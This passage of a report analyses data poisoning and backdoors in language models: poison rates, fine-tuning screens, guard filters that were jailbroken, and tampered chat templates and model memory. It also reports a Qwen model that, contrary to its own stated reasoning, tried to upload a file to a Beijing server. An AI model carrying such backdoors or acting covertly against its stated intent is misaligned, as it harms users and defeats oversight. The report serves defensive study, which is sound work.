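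A poison filter could be useful without being perfect. Suppose a corpus has a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter catches 90% of the poison while wrongly flagging 0.1% of clean documents. It would flag about a million clean documents, too many to review, but the developer could delete everything flagged and lose only about 0.1% of the corpus. That would leave 25 poisoned documents, well below the 100 that failed in experiments by Souly and colleagues. The attacker could respond by planting 2,500 to get 250 past the filter. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need to catch nearly all the poison, which is true if attackers can easily plant more. But if planting more is hard, a filter that forces them to plant ten times as much is still useful.

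Some kinds of poison are also easier to remove than others. Developers sometimes have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks but kept about two thirds of planted claims about brands. The gibberish attack that needs only 250 documents may therefore be one of the easier ones to stop. In Hu and colleagues' work with agents, poison written as ordinary prose worked much better than poison written as imitation conversations, which a filter could spot by their format. Developers also cannot always find poison by searching for its trigger. Souly and colleagues describe work by Bouaziz and colleagues in which a model learned a response to a prompt that never appeared in its training data.

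### Controlling the sources instead

Because harmful text can look like any other text, a developer might do better to check where it came from. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments or filtering them separately, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to see what has been added. The way a crawler works can also block a route for poisoning by accident. The researchers found that the text of online ads never reached the saved pages, so poison in an ad would not get into the training data.

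A developer cannot avoid the open web altogether. Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3 and all of those in FineWeb and DCLM. Reputable sources can be poisoned too. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of the text of English Wikipedia in time for the snapshots that developers download. Zhang and colleagues calculated in 2024 that this text would make up 0.27% of the OLMo models' training data, nearly three times the share they poisoned in their own experiments.

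Developers can easily block known offenders who announce themselves, as the makers of Poison Fountain do. *Anti-AI in the Wild* recommends watching for such announcements, but someone planting a backdoor is unlikely to make one. Strict source controls may also do the most harm in languages with little text online, where each source is harder to replace. Graf and colleagues warn that an attacker also needs less text to dominate what a model learns in these languages.

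### One poisoned run reaches everyone

Pretraining is arguably the worse problem because the damage spreads so far. When the customer of a fine-tuning service uploads poisoned data, the harm mostly falls on people who use that customer's model. Poison in the pretraining data goes into the base model, so it can reach every user of the developer's assistant and may pass into every model derived from it. With the company-path trigger, for example, a single poisoned base model could put a backdoor on any machine at that company where someone runs an agent made from it, without the attacker needing to get near those machines.

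Removing a backdoor could be very expensive. Graf and colleagues warn that a developer may have to retrain the model from scratch. The developer can withdraw a hosted model in an afternoon, but might hesitate because all its customers depend on it. It would hesitate much less to withdraw one customer's fine-tuned version.

A backdoor that reaches many users is more harmful, but not necessarily harder to control. A developer that hosts the model can protect every user by replacing it once. It can also take precautions that would be too expensive for a single fine-tuning job, because the cost is spread over everyone who uses the model. For example, Zhang and colleagues suggest in their 2024 paper that developers could plant harmless backdoors in their large pretraining runs, at several poison rates, and see which ones last. This would also provide measurements on large models that outside researchers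 can't afford to make.

How well a developer can trace poisoned data depends on how much data it kept. If it still has the corpus and somebody has discovered the backdoor, it may know what to search for. In Hu and colleagues' attack, for example, the poison always contained the address of the attacker's server, so one search would find most of it. Text like Poison Fountain's is harder to trace because it never repeats, and researchers had to use records of what the crawler had visited.

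Hu and colleagues think it is more practical to check an agent's actions before it takes them, since nobody can guarantee clean data. That could mean running the agent in a sealed-off environment or asking a person to approve risky commands. Such checks can stop a download from the attacker's server even if nobody knows that the model has a backdoor. They would help less against a backdoor that only changes the advice a model gives, because there is no suspicious command to block.

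## What can be planted through a fine-tuning service, and what can the provider see?

Fine-tuning services give both attackers and defenders advantages they lack in pretraining. Someone who poisons web pages has no say in how a developer trains its model and may never learn whether the poison worked. A fine-tuning customer chooses every training example, knows which base model is being trained, and can test the result within hours. But the provider receives all the data in one upload from a customer with an account, and it keeps the finished model on its own computers.

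### Who offers fine-tuning in late 2026

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages, according to *Deprecations*, the company's list of products it is retiring. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July, it extended this restriction to organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new jobs until 6 January 2027 and keep using their existing models until OpenAI retires the base models. The notice gives no reason for the closure, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI considers fine-tuning too risky.

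Other large providers still offer fine-tuning. In April, Microsoft (2026) let customers train OpenAI's o4-mini from more than 13 cloud regions by reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a grader scores the model's answers and training favours the ones that score well. Two months earlier, a Microsoft employee posting as davevoutila (2026) announced that existing customers could keep fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Hundreds of customers had already run trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions of those two models.

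Google offers the same kind of service for its Gemini models, as Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* explains. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, offers fine-tuning through Bedrock, its platform for running AI models. AWS's *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization* describes a second option, in which customers continue a model's pretraining on their own unlabelled text. This makes the distinction between pretraining and fine-tuning less clear, since a customer can upload ordinary documents instead of sample answers.

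### A job from upload to monitoring

Suppose the office-equipment firm uses a service to train its support assistant on 5,000 conversations, 50 of which link the product code KX-417 to Norden. It uploads all 5,000 in one file, with a conversation on each line. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, sets a minimum of 10 examples and suggests starting with 50 good ones. One person could read a dataset of 50 conversations in an afternoon. But customers' records are often confidential, and a provider may have promised not to read them. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that Bedrock uses a "zero operator access" approach, with some exceptions for detecting abuse.

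The firm also picks a base model. OpenAI lets customers start from a model they fine-tuned earlier, so a backdoor planted in one job could carry over to the next.

Before training begins, the provider may screen the data. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes an automatic check for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If content exceeds the severity thresholds, which customers can't change, the job fails and the customer gets a message naming the categories. Microsoft wrote this when GPT-4o was among the most advanced models customers could fine-tune, so the details may have changed. The 50 conversations about Norden would pass, because recommending a supplier is neither violent nor hateful.

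The provider then runs the training. It may train only an adapter, and customers can choose the adapter's size in Google Cloud's *Tuning API*. The provider has the weights from before and after training and could compare them, although that kind of check has problems too.

Some providers test the fine-tuned model before they let anyone use it. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories for this test, from hate and propaganda to instructions for self-harm. If too many answers fail in any category, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category it was. Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and scores the answers for the same four kinds of harm as in the data check. Google Cloud's guide describes an optional evaluation that customers can add.

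None of OpenAI's 13 categories covers a secret preference for a supplier. Even for behaviours the categories cover, the test could miss a model that misbehaves only after a secret trigger. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes this danger.

Once the model passes, the provider hosts it. For one kind of deployment, Microsoft says nobody can download a fine-tuned model and only the customer can use it. The provider also has a good record of where the model came from. In OpenAI's service, the entry for each completed job contains the customer's organisation, the training file, the base model, the settings and the random seed. If someone later discovered the Norden backdoor, OpenAI could trace the model directly to the file that trained it, whereas a developer tracing poison from the web would have to search trillions of tokens.

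This works only if somebody still has the file. Microsoft says that it doesn't store training data in connection with its safety evaluations, and that the only result it keeps from them is whether the customer may deploy the model. This protects customers' privacy, but it could leave an investigator with a backdoored model and no data to explain it.

A provider can also withdraw many models at once. OpenAI is due to switch off every fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on 23 October 2026 because the models are old, and it could do the same to models with a backdoor. It normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but it reserves the right to move faster for safety reasons.

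Finally, the provider can monitor the model in use. In April 2026 AWS said it might run automatic classifiers on models that customers had fine-tuned in Bedrock, to check both requests and answers for harmful content. For most of the OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps flagged traffic for up to 30 days. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it normally keeps all traffic for that long, and AWS staff may review what the classifiers flag. AWS can ask a customer for an explanation and suspend the customer's access if they don't respond.

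### Who would the victim be?

If the customer is the model's only user, they already know what the trigger does, so the backdoor serves to get the model past the provider's safety test rather than to deceive users. A model simply trained to stop refusing would probably fail that test. A model that refuses harmful requests unless they contain a secret phrase could pass, and the customer could then use it to write malware or run a fraud, harming people who have never used the service.

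The provider may still catch this customer, because the customer has to use the trigger on the provider's servers, where a classifier can read the model's answers. The classifier only has to recognise a harmful answer, so it doesn't need to know the trigger. For hidden misuse, live monitoring may therefore be more useful than any test before deployment. A developer gives up this check when it publishes a model's weights.

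Monitoring is much less useful when the model is used by people other than the customer who fine-tuned it. The office-equipment firm might itself have planted the preference for Norden in return for a commission. The firm's users would then be the victims, and a classifier for violence or hate would not flag their conversations.

The firm could also be a victim, if it bought its conversations from a supplier who had added the Norden ones. This is arguably the most hopeful case for the provider, because the firm wants the backdoor found and, unlike the provider, knows what it meant to teach the assistant. The provider could show the firm anything suspicious in its data and expect an honest answer.

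### A hundred poisoned examples can be enough

Souly and colleagues, who planted gibberish backdoors in pretraining with 250 documents, also tested a fine-tuning backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests containing a trigger. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, on datasets like those developers use for safety training, and varied the number of poisoned samples and the amount of clean data.

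The number of poisoned samples mattered far more than the amount of clean data, even when clean data rose from 1,000 samples to 100,000, which dilutes 100 poisoned samples from about 10% of the dataset to 0.1%. Each result was the median of five training runs. Souly and colleagues looked more closely at one model trained on 1,000 samples, 100 of them poisoned. It complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and with none that didn't. When given a similar but incorrect trigger, it behaved normally 93% of the time.

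Souly and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Again the amount of clean data hardly mattered, but the model needed more poisoned samples than Llama. They couldn't tell why, because OpenAI doesn't publish how its service trains models. They also used the service to plant a backdoor that made the model answer in German. For this backdoor, results varied more with 30 to 60 poisoned samples, so they ran extra repeats with those amounts. The variation suggests that the backdoor began to take hold somewhere in that range.

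These jobs ran and the backdoors worked, so whatever checks OpenAI applied did not prevent the attack. This is the most direct evidence here about a commercial service, but GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, and the result doesn't show how well OpenAI or anyone else would screen such a job in late 2026.

The finding about clean data also depends on the order of the samples. It holds when the poisoned samples are mixed randomly with the clean ones. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned samples first, the attack success rate fell close to zero after training on about 100,000 clean samples.

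A dishonest customer writes the whole dataset and could poison half of it, though a smaller share is easier to hide. The small number of bad records needed matters more to an honest customer with a dishonest supplier, because these experiments suggest that a hundred bad records would do harm even among 100,000 good ones.

### Poisoned data for agents

*Malice in Agentland*, by Boisvert and colleagues, studied what can happen when an honest customer unknowingly fine-tunes a model on poisoned data. The researchers fine-tuned agents on records of earlier tasks, each showing what an agent saw and what it did next. Some agents used software tools to serve an imaginary shop's customers in the τ-Bench benchmark, and others browsed websites in WebArena, another benchmark. In most of the experiments, the backdoor made the agent send a user's private information, or the details of the task, to the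 attacker's server. The researchers trained open-weight models themselves, so they did not test what a commercial provider would let through.

In the first experiment, the attacker supplied some of the records. For tool use, 100 poisoned records among about 4,000 clean ones gave the 97% attack success rate mentioned earlier, while 40 had no effect. Browsing required more poisoned records. With 45,000 clean records, 225 poisoned ones was the smallest number that had any effect, and 454 gave a 99.1% success rate. The poisoned agents did their ordinary tasks about as well as clean ones.

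Larger models weren't safer. With 200 poisoned records of tool use, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion weights and more than 99% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. A cruder backdoor, which made a browsing agent leave for the attacker's website when triggered, succeeded in 69% of tasks. But the agent completed only 5% of its tasks, so its owner would soon notice that something was wrong.

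In the second experiment, the attacker misled the teacher model that produced the records by hiding instructions in a tool or in web pages. The teacher's mistakes became 200 poisoned tool-use records (5% of the total) and 1,242 poisoned browsing records (2.3%). The browsing records had first passed two automatic quality reviews. After fine-tuning, the agents followed the same hidden instructions in 100% of tool-use tasks and 92% of browsing tasks, far more often than before.

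The owner of such an agent might be pleased with it, because fine-tuning also made it better at its tasks. The share of tasks completed rose from 23% to 44% on tool use and from under 1% to 16% on browsing. Boisvert and colleagues had two guard models check what the agents saw and did as they ran, but this did little to stop the leaks. On tool use, the attack still succeeded every time. On browsing, its success rate was 92% without a guard, 85% with one guard and 93% with the other.

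### What four filters caught

Boisvert and colleagues also tested whether a developer could have screened out the poisoned records before training. They used four guardrail models, which are language models trained to recognise unsafe content. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the share of poisoned records the filter caught, and the second is its false-positive rate.

| Filter | Tool use, poisoned records supplied | Browsing, poisoned records supplied | Tool use, teacher misled | Browsing, teacher misled |
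|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.0% / 0.9% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0.0% / 0.9% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| AprielGuard | 4.3% / 6.3% | 3.2% / 0.6% | 9.7% / 6.5% | 69.3% / 0.0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.0% / 0.2% | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0.0% / 0.4% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.8% / 51.8% | 7.5% / 9.3% | 20.8% / 50.3% | 6.6% / 6.0% |

When the attacker supplied the records, no filter caught more than 8% of them.

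Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard caught none of the records from the misled teacher, even though these records still contained the instructions that had misled it and so should have been easier to spot. Boisvert and colleagues think the instructions also jailbroke the filters.

AprielGuard's result on browsing was by far the best, with 69% of the poisoned records caught and almost no false alarms. Boisvert and colleagues argue that even this would not have been enough, because about 380 of the 1,242 poisoned records would have remained, more than the 225 at which the attack began to work in the first experiment. That comparison supports their argument but doesn't settle it, because 225 records had only some effect and the first experiment used a different trigger. Their argument is stronger for tool use. GPT-OSS-Safeguard would have missed 158 of the 200 poisoned records, when 100 had been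 enough for a 97% success rate, and it would also have discarded half of the clean data.

These are general safety filters that were not built to find backdoors. A filter trained on examples of poisoned records might do better, but *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* notes that researchers have shown limits to what judging samples one at a time can find.

Providers can't simply make their filters stricter either, because that would block more honest customers. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer complained that OpenAI had rejected a clean dataset as unsafe. In another, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer said that the same dataset and settings that had once produced a model that passed the evals now produced one that failed. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to stop this. Nobody has verified either customer's account, but a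 company that depends on fine-tuned models would have good reason to leave a provider that kept rejecting them by mistake.

### Looking at the whole job

A provider doesn't have to delete the flagged samples and train on the rest. It can also count the flags and refuse the job, or send it to a person for review. Suppose a dataset contains *C* clean records and *P* poisoned ones, and the filter has a false-positive rate *f* and catches a share *d* of the poison. The number of flags to expect is

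$$
F = fC + dP
$$

AprielGuard would flag about 861 of the 1,242 poisoned browsing records from the misled teacher (*dP* = 0.693 × 1,242). Its false-positive rate rounds to zero, so the roughly 53,000 clean records would add fewer than 30 flags. A provider that stopped any job with more than 100 flags would have stopped this one, whereas only deleting the flagged records might have left enough poison to plant the backdoor. Microsoft's screening is already somewhat similar, since it fails the whole job when it finds harmful content above its threshold.

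Counting flagged records doesn't help the provider when the filter can barely distinguish poisoned records from clean ones. AprielGuard would flag about 252 of the 4,000 clean tool-use records that the attacker supplied. Adding 100 poisoned records would raise the expected total to about 256, so the job would still look like an honest one.

The provider could also look for patterns across records. Each of the 50 conversations about Norden is harmless by itself. But if Norden is recommended in every conversation that mentions KX-417 and in hardly any others, a program that counts which words predict which answers could find the link. It would also find hundreds of links that the firm wanted, such as those between printers and the right toner. The provider can't tell which links the firm wanted, but it could send the firm the list. The firm might see at once that Norden didn't belong there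 if a supplier had poisoned its data, but it would say that everything was fine if it had planted the link itself.

The same idea could work for agents. A provider could easily count a server address that appears in 100 of 4,100 records and ask the customer why its agent sends data there. Boisvert and colleagues say existing filters fail partly because they check inputs and outputs in isolation. A list of words or addresses would help less against a trigger such as a topic or writing style, which may not depend on any particular word.

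When a fine-tuning job fails safety checks, OpenAI and Microsoft both tell the customer which categories caused the failure, and Microsoft doesn't charge for the job. This feedback helps honest customers fix their data, but attackers can use it too, and they wouldn't get it by poisoning web data. Each attempt goes through the customer's account, though, so a provider that recorded failures across jobs could notice someone who kept trying.

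A provider can change the training as well as inspect the data. Souly and colleagues found in their experiments that an attacker needed more poisoned samples when the learning rate was lower, which makes each sample change the weights less. A provider could cap the learning rate at a low value, though honest customers might then need more data or longer training.

In BackdoorAlign, a 2024 method by Wang and colleagues, the provider plants a benevolent backdoor. The method works only if the provider keeps the triggering string secret, because a customer who knew the string could include it in harmful examples and train the model to ignore it.

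It is less clear what would happen if the customer had also planted a backdoor. A request could then contain both the provider's string, which the model has learned to answer with a refusal, and the customer's trigger, which it has learned to answer with compliance. Neither set of examples includes both, so experiments would be needed to find out how the model responds. BackdoorAlign would also do nothing about Norden, because the assistant's preference has nothing to do with refusing harmful requests.

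In 2026 Li and colleagues tested attacks and defences from before, during and after fine-tuning against each other under the same conditions. Defences designed for one stage seldom worked against attacks from another, and their success also depended on the model's architecture and existing safety training. A provider that adopted BackdoorAlign would therefore need to retest it on each new base model, against customers who plant backdoors as well as those who only weaken refusals.

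## What does a developer lose control of once the weights are published?

A fine-tuning provider can screen data, test models, watch traffic and shut a model down because the weights never leave its computers. A developer that publishes its weights has none of these powers over the copies other people download, and it can't change or delete those copies.

Suppose the laboratory whose model ended up in the hospital learns that its published weights contain a backdoor. It can post a corrected version with a warning and ask Hugging Face to take down the old files, which would stop new downloads from that site. But the hospital runs a copy that a stranger compressed and a contractor fine-tuned. Somebody at the hospital would have to hear the warning, realise that it applies to a file from a different account, find a compressed copy of the corrected version and probably have the contractor repeat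 the fine-tuning.

The developer also loses the safeguards it runs alongside the model. In joint guidance covered by Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA write that such safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" when other organisations hold the weights. Classifiers that read requests and answers are separate programs, so someone who downloads a model gets it without them. Post-training puts refusals in the weights, so they come with the download, but anyone who has the weights can train them away, as Lermen and colleagues did with Llama 2-Chat.

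A developer that publishes a model's weights loses control of live monitoring. In a fine-tuning service, the developer could use it to catch a customer who gets harmful answers with a secret trigger. Only the deployer can set up monitoring for a downloaded model, and a deployer who wants the harmful answers won't do so.

### How altered copies multiply

Anyone with the weights can also publish a changed version. Some people fine-tune a model for a particular job, share an adapter or compress the weights to fit on a laptop. Others merge models by combining the weights of two or more into one. Many people also want models that never refuse. According to ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, a process called abliteration removes refusals by finding the direction in a model's internal calculations that is associated with refusing and subtracting it. Hugging Face has abliterated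 builds of most popular open-weight models, including Qwen, Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

One derivative often becomes the starting point for the next. A repository named "Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-Claude-4.6-Opus-Reasoning-Distilled-GGUF" appeared on Hugging Face in 2026. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) lists it among several uploads that installed malware. The name suggests a model from Alibaba's Qwen family that was trained to imitate the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude and then compressed. The attackers presumably chose it because many honest uploads have similar names.

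The best recent count, by Fogel and colleagues, covers only compressed files. They found 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face, about ten per repository. Many files in a repository are probably the same model compressed by different amounts, so the number of repositories is a better guide to the number of derivatives. GGUF made up about 89.5% of the compressed models on the site. These figures leave out adapters, as well as fine-tunes and merges shared in other formats.

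Reuse is heavily concentrated in some model families. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, according to the site's spring 2026 report, cited in CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*. A backdoor in a popular base model could therefore spread widely if it survives the changes people make to the model.

Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can also weaken its safeguards while leaving its performance on tasks intact, so users may have no reason to notice. Abliterated builds, which have had their refusals removed, are especially hard to check. Users who want a model that doesn't refuse can't simply go back to the official release, and comparing the two sets of weights would show differences even if removing the refusals was the only change.

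### How cheap is it to plant a backdoor?

In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, said she had poisoned an open-weight model with ten training examples. Digital Trends reports that it took about an hour and cost under $100. In a post quoted by the French news report *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, she says that in a harmless first test she easily trained a model to write JavaScript names in one style even when the instructions demanded another. She then trained it to produce code with a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. Larger models were easier to poison.

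Neither news report specifies the model, the trigger or the attack success rate, or makes clear whether the dangerous code appeared only with a trigger. If the model always wrote it, this was poisoning without a backdoor, and an ordinary code review might catch it. Ten examples is also far fewer than Boisvert and colleagues needed for their agents, on which 40 poisoned records had no effect. Both results could be right, since a model may learn to insert one kind of flaw into code more easily than it learns a sequence of actions.

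ProjectDiscovery published its attack on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 6 October. The company trained the model on 625 examples, 125 of them poisoned. Training took about two and a half hours, and the company puts the total cost at under $50. In its test, the backdoor fired on all 50 prompts with the trigger, and the model responded correctly to all 50 without it. With so few prompts, the true attack success rate could be as low as about 94%, but that would make little difference to a victim.

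A smaller model, with 1.5 billion weights, needed less poisoned data. When 15 of its 1,500 training examples were poisoned, the attack's success rate ranged from 75% to 98% over three runs, and the model's accuracy on clean prompts stayed at 99% or more. ProjectDiscovery thinks the larger model needed more because it had a harder task, choosing among eleven tools instead of two. The backdoored model contained only a web address from which to fetch a program, so the attacker could change what the backdoor did months later without changing the weights. Hu and colleagues used the same idea in their pretraining experiments.

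ProjectDiscovery connected its model directly to the coding tool, so the test doesn't show whether a separate check on the agent's commands would have stopped the leak. The company sells security testing and has a commercial reason to publish alarming results, but its numbers aren't surprising given the earlier work of Souly and colleagues.

*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes how another company, AISLE, used adapters to plant a backdoor with a less obvious trigger in five open-weight models. The models behaved normally on every other task the company tried, but when asked to change a file in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, they included malicious code in every output. Trying thousands of strange phrases would not reveal this backdoor, because its trigger is an ordinary request that a kernel developer would make on the first day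 of using the model.

### A backdoor in a model's memory

In the fourth demonstration, *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) attacked the built-in memory of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with 176 billion weights that Alibaba released in August. Only some recent models have such a memory. The same team, from Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe, also studied chat templates.

This memory is a large table of learned values. As the model reads, each short sequence of tokens selects entries from the table. The model transforms those entries and adds some of the result to its ongoing calculation, while a gate sets how much it adds. In simplified form,

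$$
h' = h + \alpha\, W e
$$

where *h* is the model's internal state before the addition and *h*′ the state after it, *e* is the entry from the table, *W* is the set of weights that transforms the entry, and α is the gate, a number between 0 and 1.

The memory suits a backdoor because a trigger always selects the same entries. The researchers left the table unchanged and modified only the 32.8 million weights (0.019% of the model) that transform entries and set the gate. To test whether the backdoor worked through the memory, they built a tiny model with 14.2 million weights, in which the attack success rate was 96.6%. When they restored the clean entries or closed the gates over the trigger, the rate fell to 0.32% or less, even though the trigger was still in the input.

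The table shows how often Qwen3.8-Flash-Next complied with harmful requests from two standard test sets.

| | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original model, trigger | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Backdoored model, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Backdoored model, trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

The backdoor failed about half the time on HarmBench, so it was much less reliable than ProjectDiscovery's, but someone who wants a harmful answer can ask again. The researchers put every request inside a jailbreak prompt, so these figures don't show how the trigger would affect a plain request. They trained a separate copy of the model for each test set. The copy trained for AdvBench still complied with 45.0% of the triggered HarmBench requests, so its backdoor extended beyond the requests it was trained on. On 100 ordinary factual questions,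 it scored 84%, compared with 87% for the original, but that difference is too small to mean much with so few questions.

A user who verified only the main body of the downloaded model, or only the memory table, would miss this attack. Fogel and colleagues wrote a program that compares all the relevant files with a list signed by the publisher. It rejected the altered model, but it could not have caught a backdoor that was already there when the publisher signed the list.

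BadEngram is a preprint, and the other three are demonstrations by people working for security companies, so none has been peer-reviewed. Still, the four used different models and kinds of trigger, and almost anyone could afford the training costs that Paxton-Fear and ProjectDiscovery report. It is harder to estimate how many people an attacker could persuade to download the resulting model.

### Malicious files, chat templates and weights

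An attacker can put harmful code in a model's files, alter its chat template or train harmful behaviour into its weights. News reports about malicious models often confuse these three dangers, and a user may see the same upload in each case, but each requires different checks.

| | Code in the files | Altered chat template | Behaviour in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it affect? | The computer that loads the model | The instructions that reach the model | How the model responds to its input |
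| Do file scanners look for it? | Yes, but they can miss it | Generally not | No |
| How can a user get rid of it? | Delete the files and clean the computer | Restore the original template | Replace the weights with a trusted copy, or try to repair them |

Malicious code is the danger with the most confirmed cases. In spring 2026, somebody copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, an open-weight model for finding personal information in text, and uploaded a fake under a similar name. The page included instructions to run a script, which installed a program that stole data from browsers and cryptocurrency wallets. The Hacker News reports that the fake topped Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, though the attackers had probably inflated that number. The contractor in the hospital example, who trusted a file because it had 40,000 downloads,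 could have been deceived in the same way. Hugging Face eventually disabled access to the fake, but this didn't help people who had already run the script.

A file in Pickle, a common format for saving models, can run code as soon as the computer loads it, even if the user never runs a script. The security company Protect AI examined more than four million models on Hugging Face and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them, according to The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026). Those flagged models are about 1.3% of the total, and many of the flagged issues may be harmless.

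Far fewer models have been found to contain actual malicious code. The Next Web reports that another security company, JFrog, found more than 100 models that could run arbitrary code. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a JFrog study that found malicious code in 400 of over a million models. The figures may come from different scans, but both suggest that such files are rare. Scanners also miss some of them. Attackers got past Hugging Face's pickle scanner by compressing their files in a format it wasn't designed to handle.

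An altered chat template can carry a backdoor without breaking any rule that a scanner enforces. When the trigger appears, the template adds a hidden instruction to the conversation, and the model follows it. Fogel and colleagues needed fewer than ten extra lines, in templates that can run to hundreds, and their poisoned files passed all of Hugging Face's automatic scans. The altered templates made models give wrong answers, and also made them include the attacker's web addresses in more than 80% of triggered answers. In tests on agents, covering 3,868 episodes across two benchmarks, the backdoor got past every defence against hidden instructions that the benchmarks offered.

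Templates should nevertheless be an easier problem to fix than weights, because people can read them, which nobody could do with billions of weights. The roughly 180,000 repositories with GGUF files contained only 3,130 distinct templates. A small team could review all of those, and a hosting site could then flag any new template not on the approved list. Some of the flagged templates would be legitimate improvements, but there would be few enough to check by hand.

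A file scanner can't detect a backdoor in the weights themselves, because the backdoor consists of ordinary numbers stored in the ordinary way. A clean scan therefore gives no information about how the model will behave. Researchers are developing other tools that search the weights for signs of a backdoor, and those need a separate assessment.

### Has anyone found a weight-level backdoor outside research?

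The reporting on these incidents includes no confirmed case of a backdoor trained into a model. The malicious uploads that The Hacker News and The Next Web describe did their harm through code that ran on the victim's computer, which required no model training.

The closest candidate came in October 2026 from Cohere, a Canadian AI company. Cohere had asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use any tools, but then tried to send a short test file to an Alibaba Cloud server in Beijing. Cohere's test environment blocked the connection. CNA reports that this behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 actions. A single user would rarely see it, but there could be up to 100 attempts a week on a service handling 10 million actions in that time.

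Cohere said it couldn't tell whether someone had added the behaviour deliberately or it was left over from training. Outside researchers thought the second explanation was more likely. The Indian Express' *Alibaba's AI model tried to 'secretly' reach China server* explains that Alibaba probably trained the model in thousands of practice environments. If many of them saved files to Alibaba's servers, the model could have learned to do the same.

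Critics also objected to how Cohere had looked for a cause. Cohere gave the model the beginning of a network command to complete, and the model might have produced an Alibaba address simply because it had seen so many. Cohere replied that the first attempt happened without any such prompt, and it published its logs and a script for repeating the test. UA.News' *Cohere says Qwen tried to contact a server in China* describes one sceptic who studied them and was convinced that the model could invent suspicious addresses, but found no confirmation of a planted backdoor. *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) still drew the same distinction on 12 November.

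Cohere competes with Alibaba, so it had a motive to publicise the incident, but it published the logs so others could judge them. The strongest reason to doubt that this was a backdoor is that nobody has identified a trigger. A rare, unexplained action can be dangerous without being a backdoor. Even if Alibaba had planted one, the incident would be an example of a dishonest publisher rather than of a developer losing control after release.

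The lack of confirmed cases is only modest evidence that weight-level backdoors are rare. A well-made backdoor would stay hidden from most users, and few people check for one. But criminals have had little reason to build one while they could steal passwords with a fake download page and a script. That could change if hosting sites get better at blocking malicious code, or if more companies let downloaded models run commands on their computers.

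### What outsiders can do with published weights

flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a blog post replying to Semgrep, argues that publishing weights also gives people a kind of control they don't have over a closed service. A hostile fine-tune is a new file with a new hash, so it doesn't affect anyone who sticks to the official release. A closed provider can change the weights behind its service at any time, and customers may have no way of knowing. The post also argues that established methods, such as signing files and controlling who may publish under a given name, already deal with malicious copies.

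Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argues that having a model's weights barely helps anyone predict what it will do. It calls for independent auditors and standards for recording where models come from.

The two sides are partly talking about different abilities. A user can freeze an open-weight model, or check that it hasn't changed since last month, without understanding its weights. A customer of a closed service can do neither. But these abilities only protect against later changes. If the official release already contains a backdoor, a user who freezes the model keeps the backdoor and may miss a corrected version. Understanding the weights well enough to rule out a backdoor is much harder, and Semgrep is probably right on this point.

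Using only the official release is also less practical than flyingpenguin suggests, because many people can't run it. They need a compressed copy, whose hash won't match the original's. The contractor could have avoided the stranger's file by compressing the laboratory's weights itself. That would have taken some skill and briefly required a larger computer, but the contractor would have had one fewer party to trust.

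The Qwen incident supports both arguments. Because Alibaba had published the weights, a competitor could test the model in its own isolated environment and outsiders could investigate the claim. Check Point, another security company, ran replays that Wes discusses. With a closed model, outsiders would have depended on Alibaba to keep the same version available and could not have examined the weights. Yet even with the weights, the logs and a script, Cohere and its critics could not settle why the model behaved as it did.

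## Does further fine-tuning remove a backdoor that someone else planted?

People who download a model often train it further, and they might hope that this removes any backdoor it came with. In the hospital example, the contractor trained an adapter on 8,000 discharge letters. If the stranger's compressed file already contained a backdoor, this training might have removed it by accident, but the contractor couldn't count on that. In experiments, attack success rates after fine-tuning on clean data have ranged from 0% to 100%.

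### Why clean data can leave a backdoor in place

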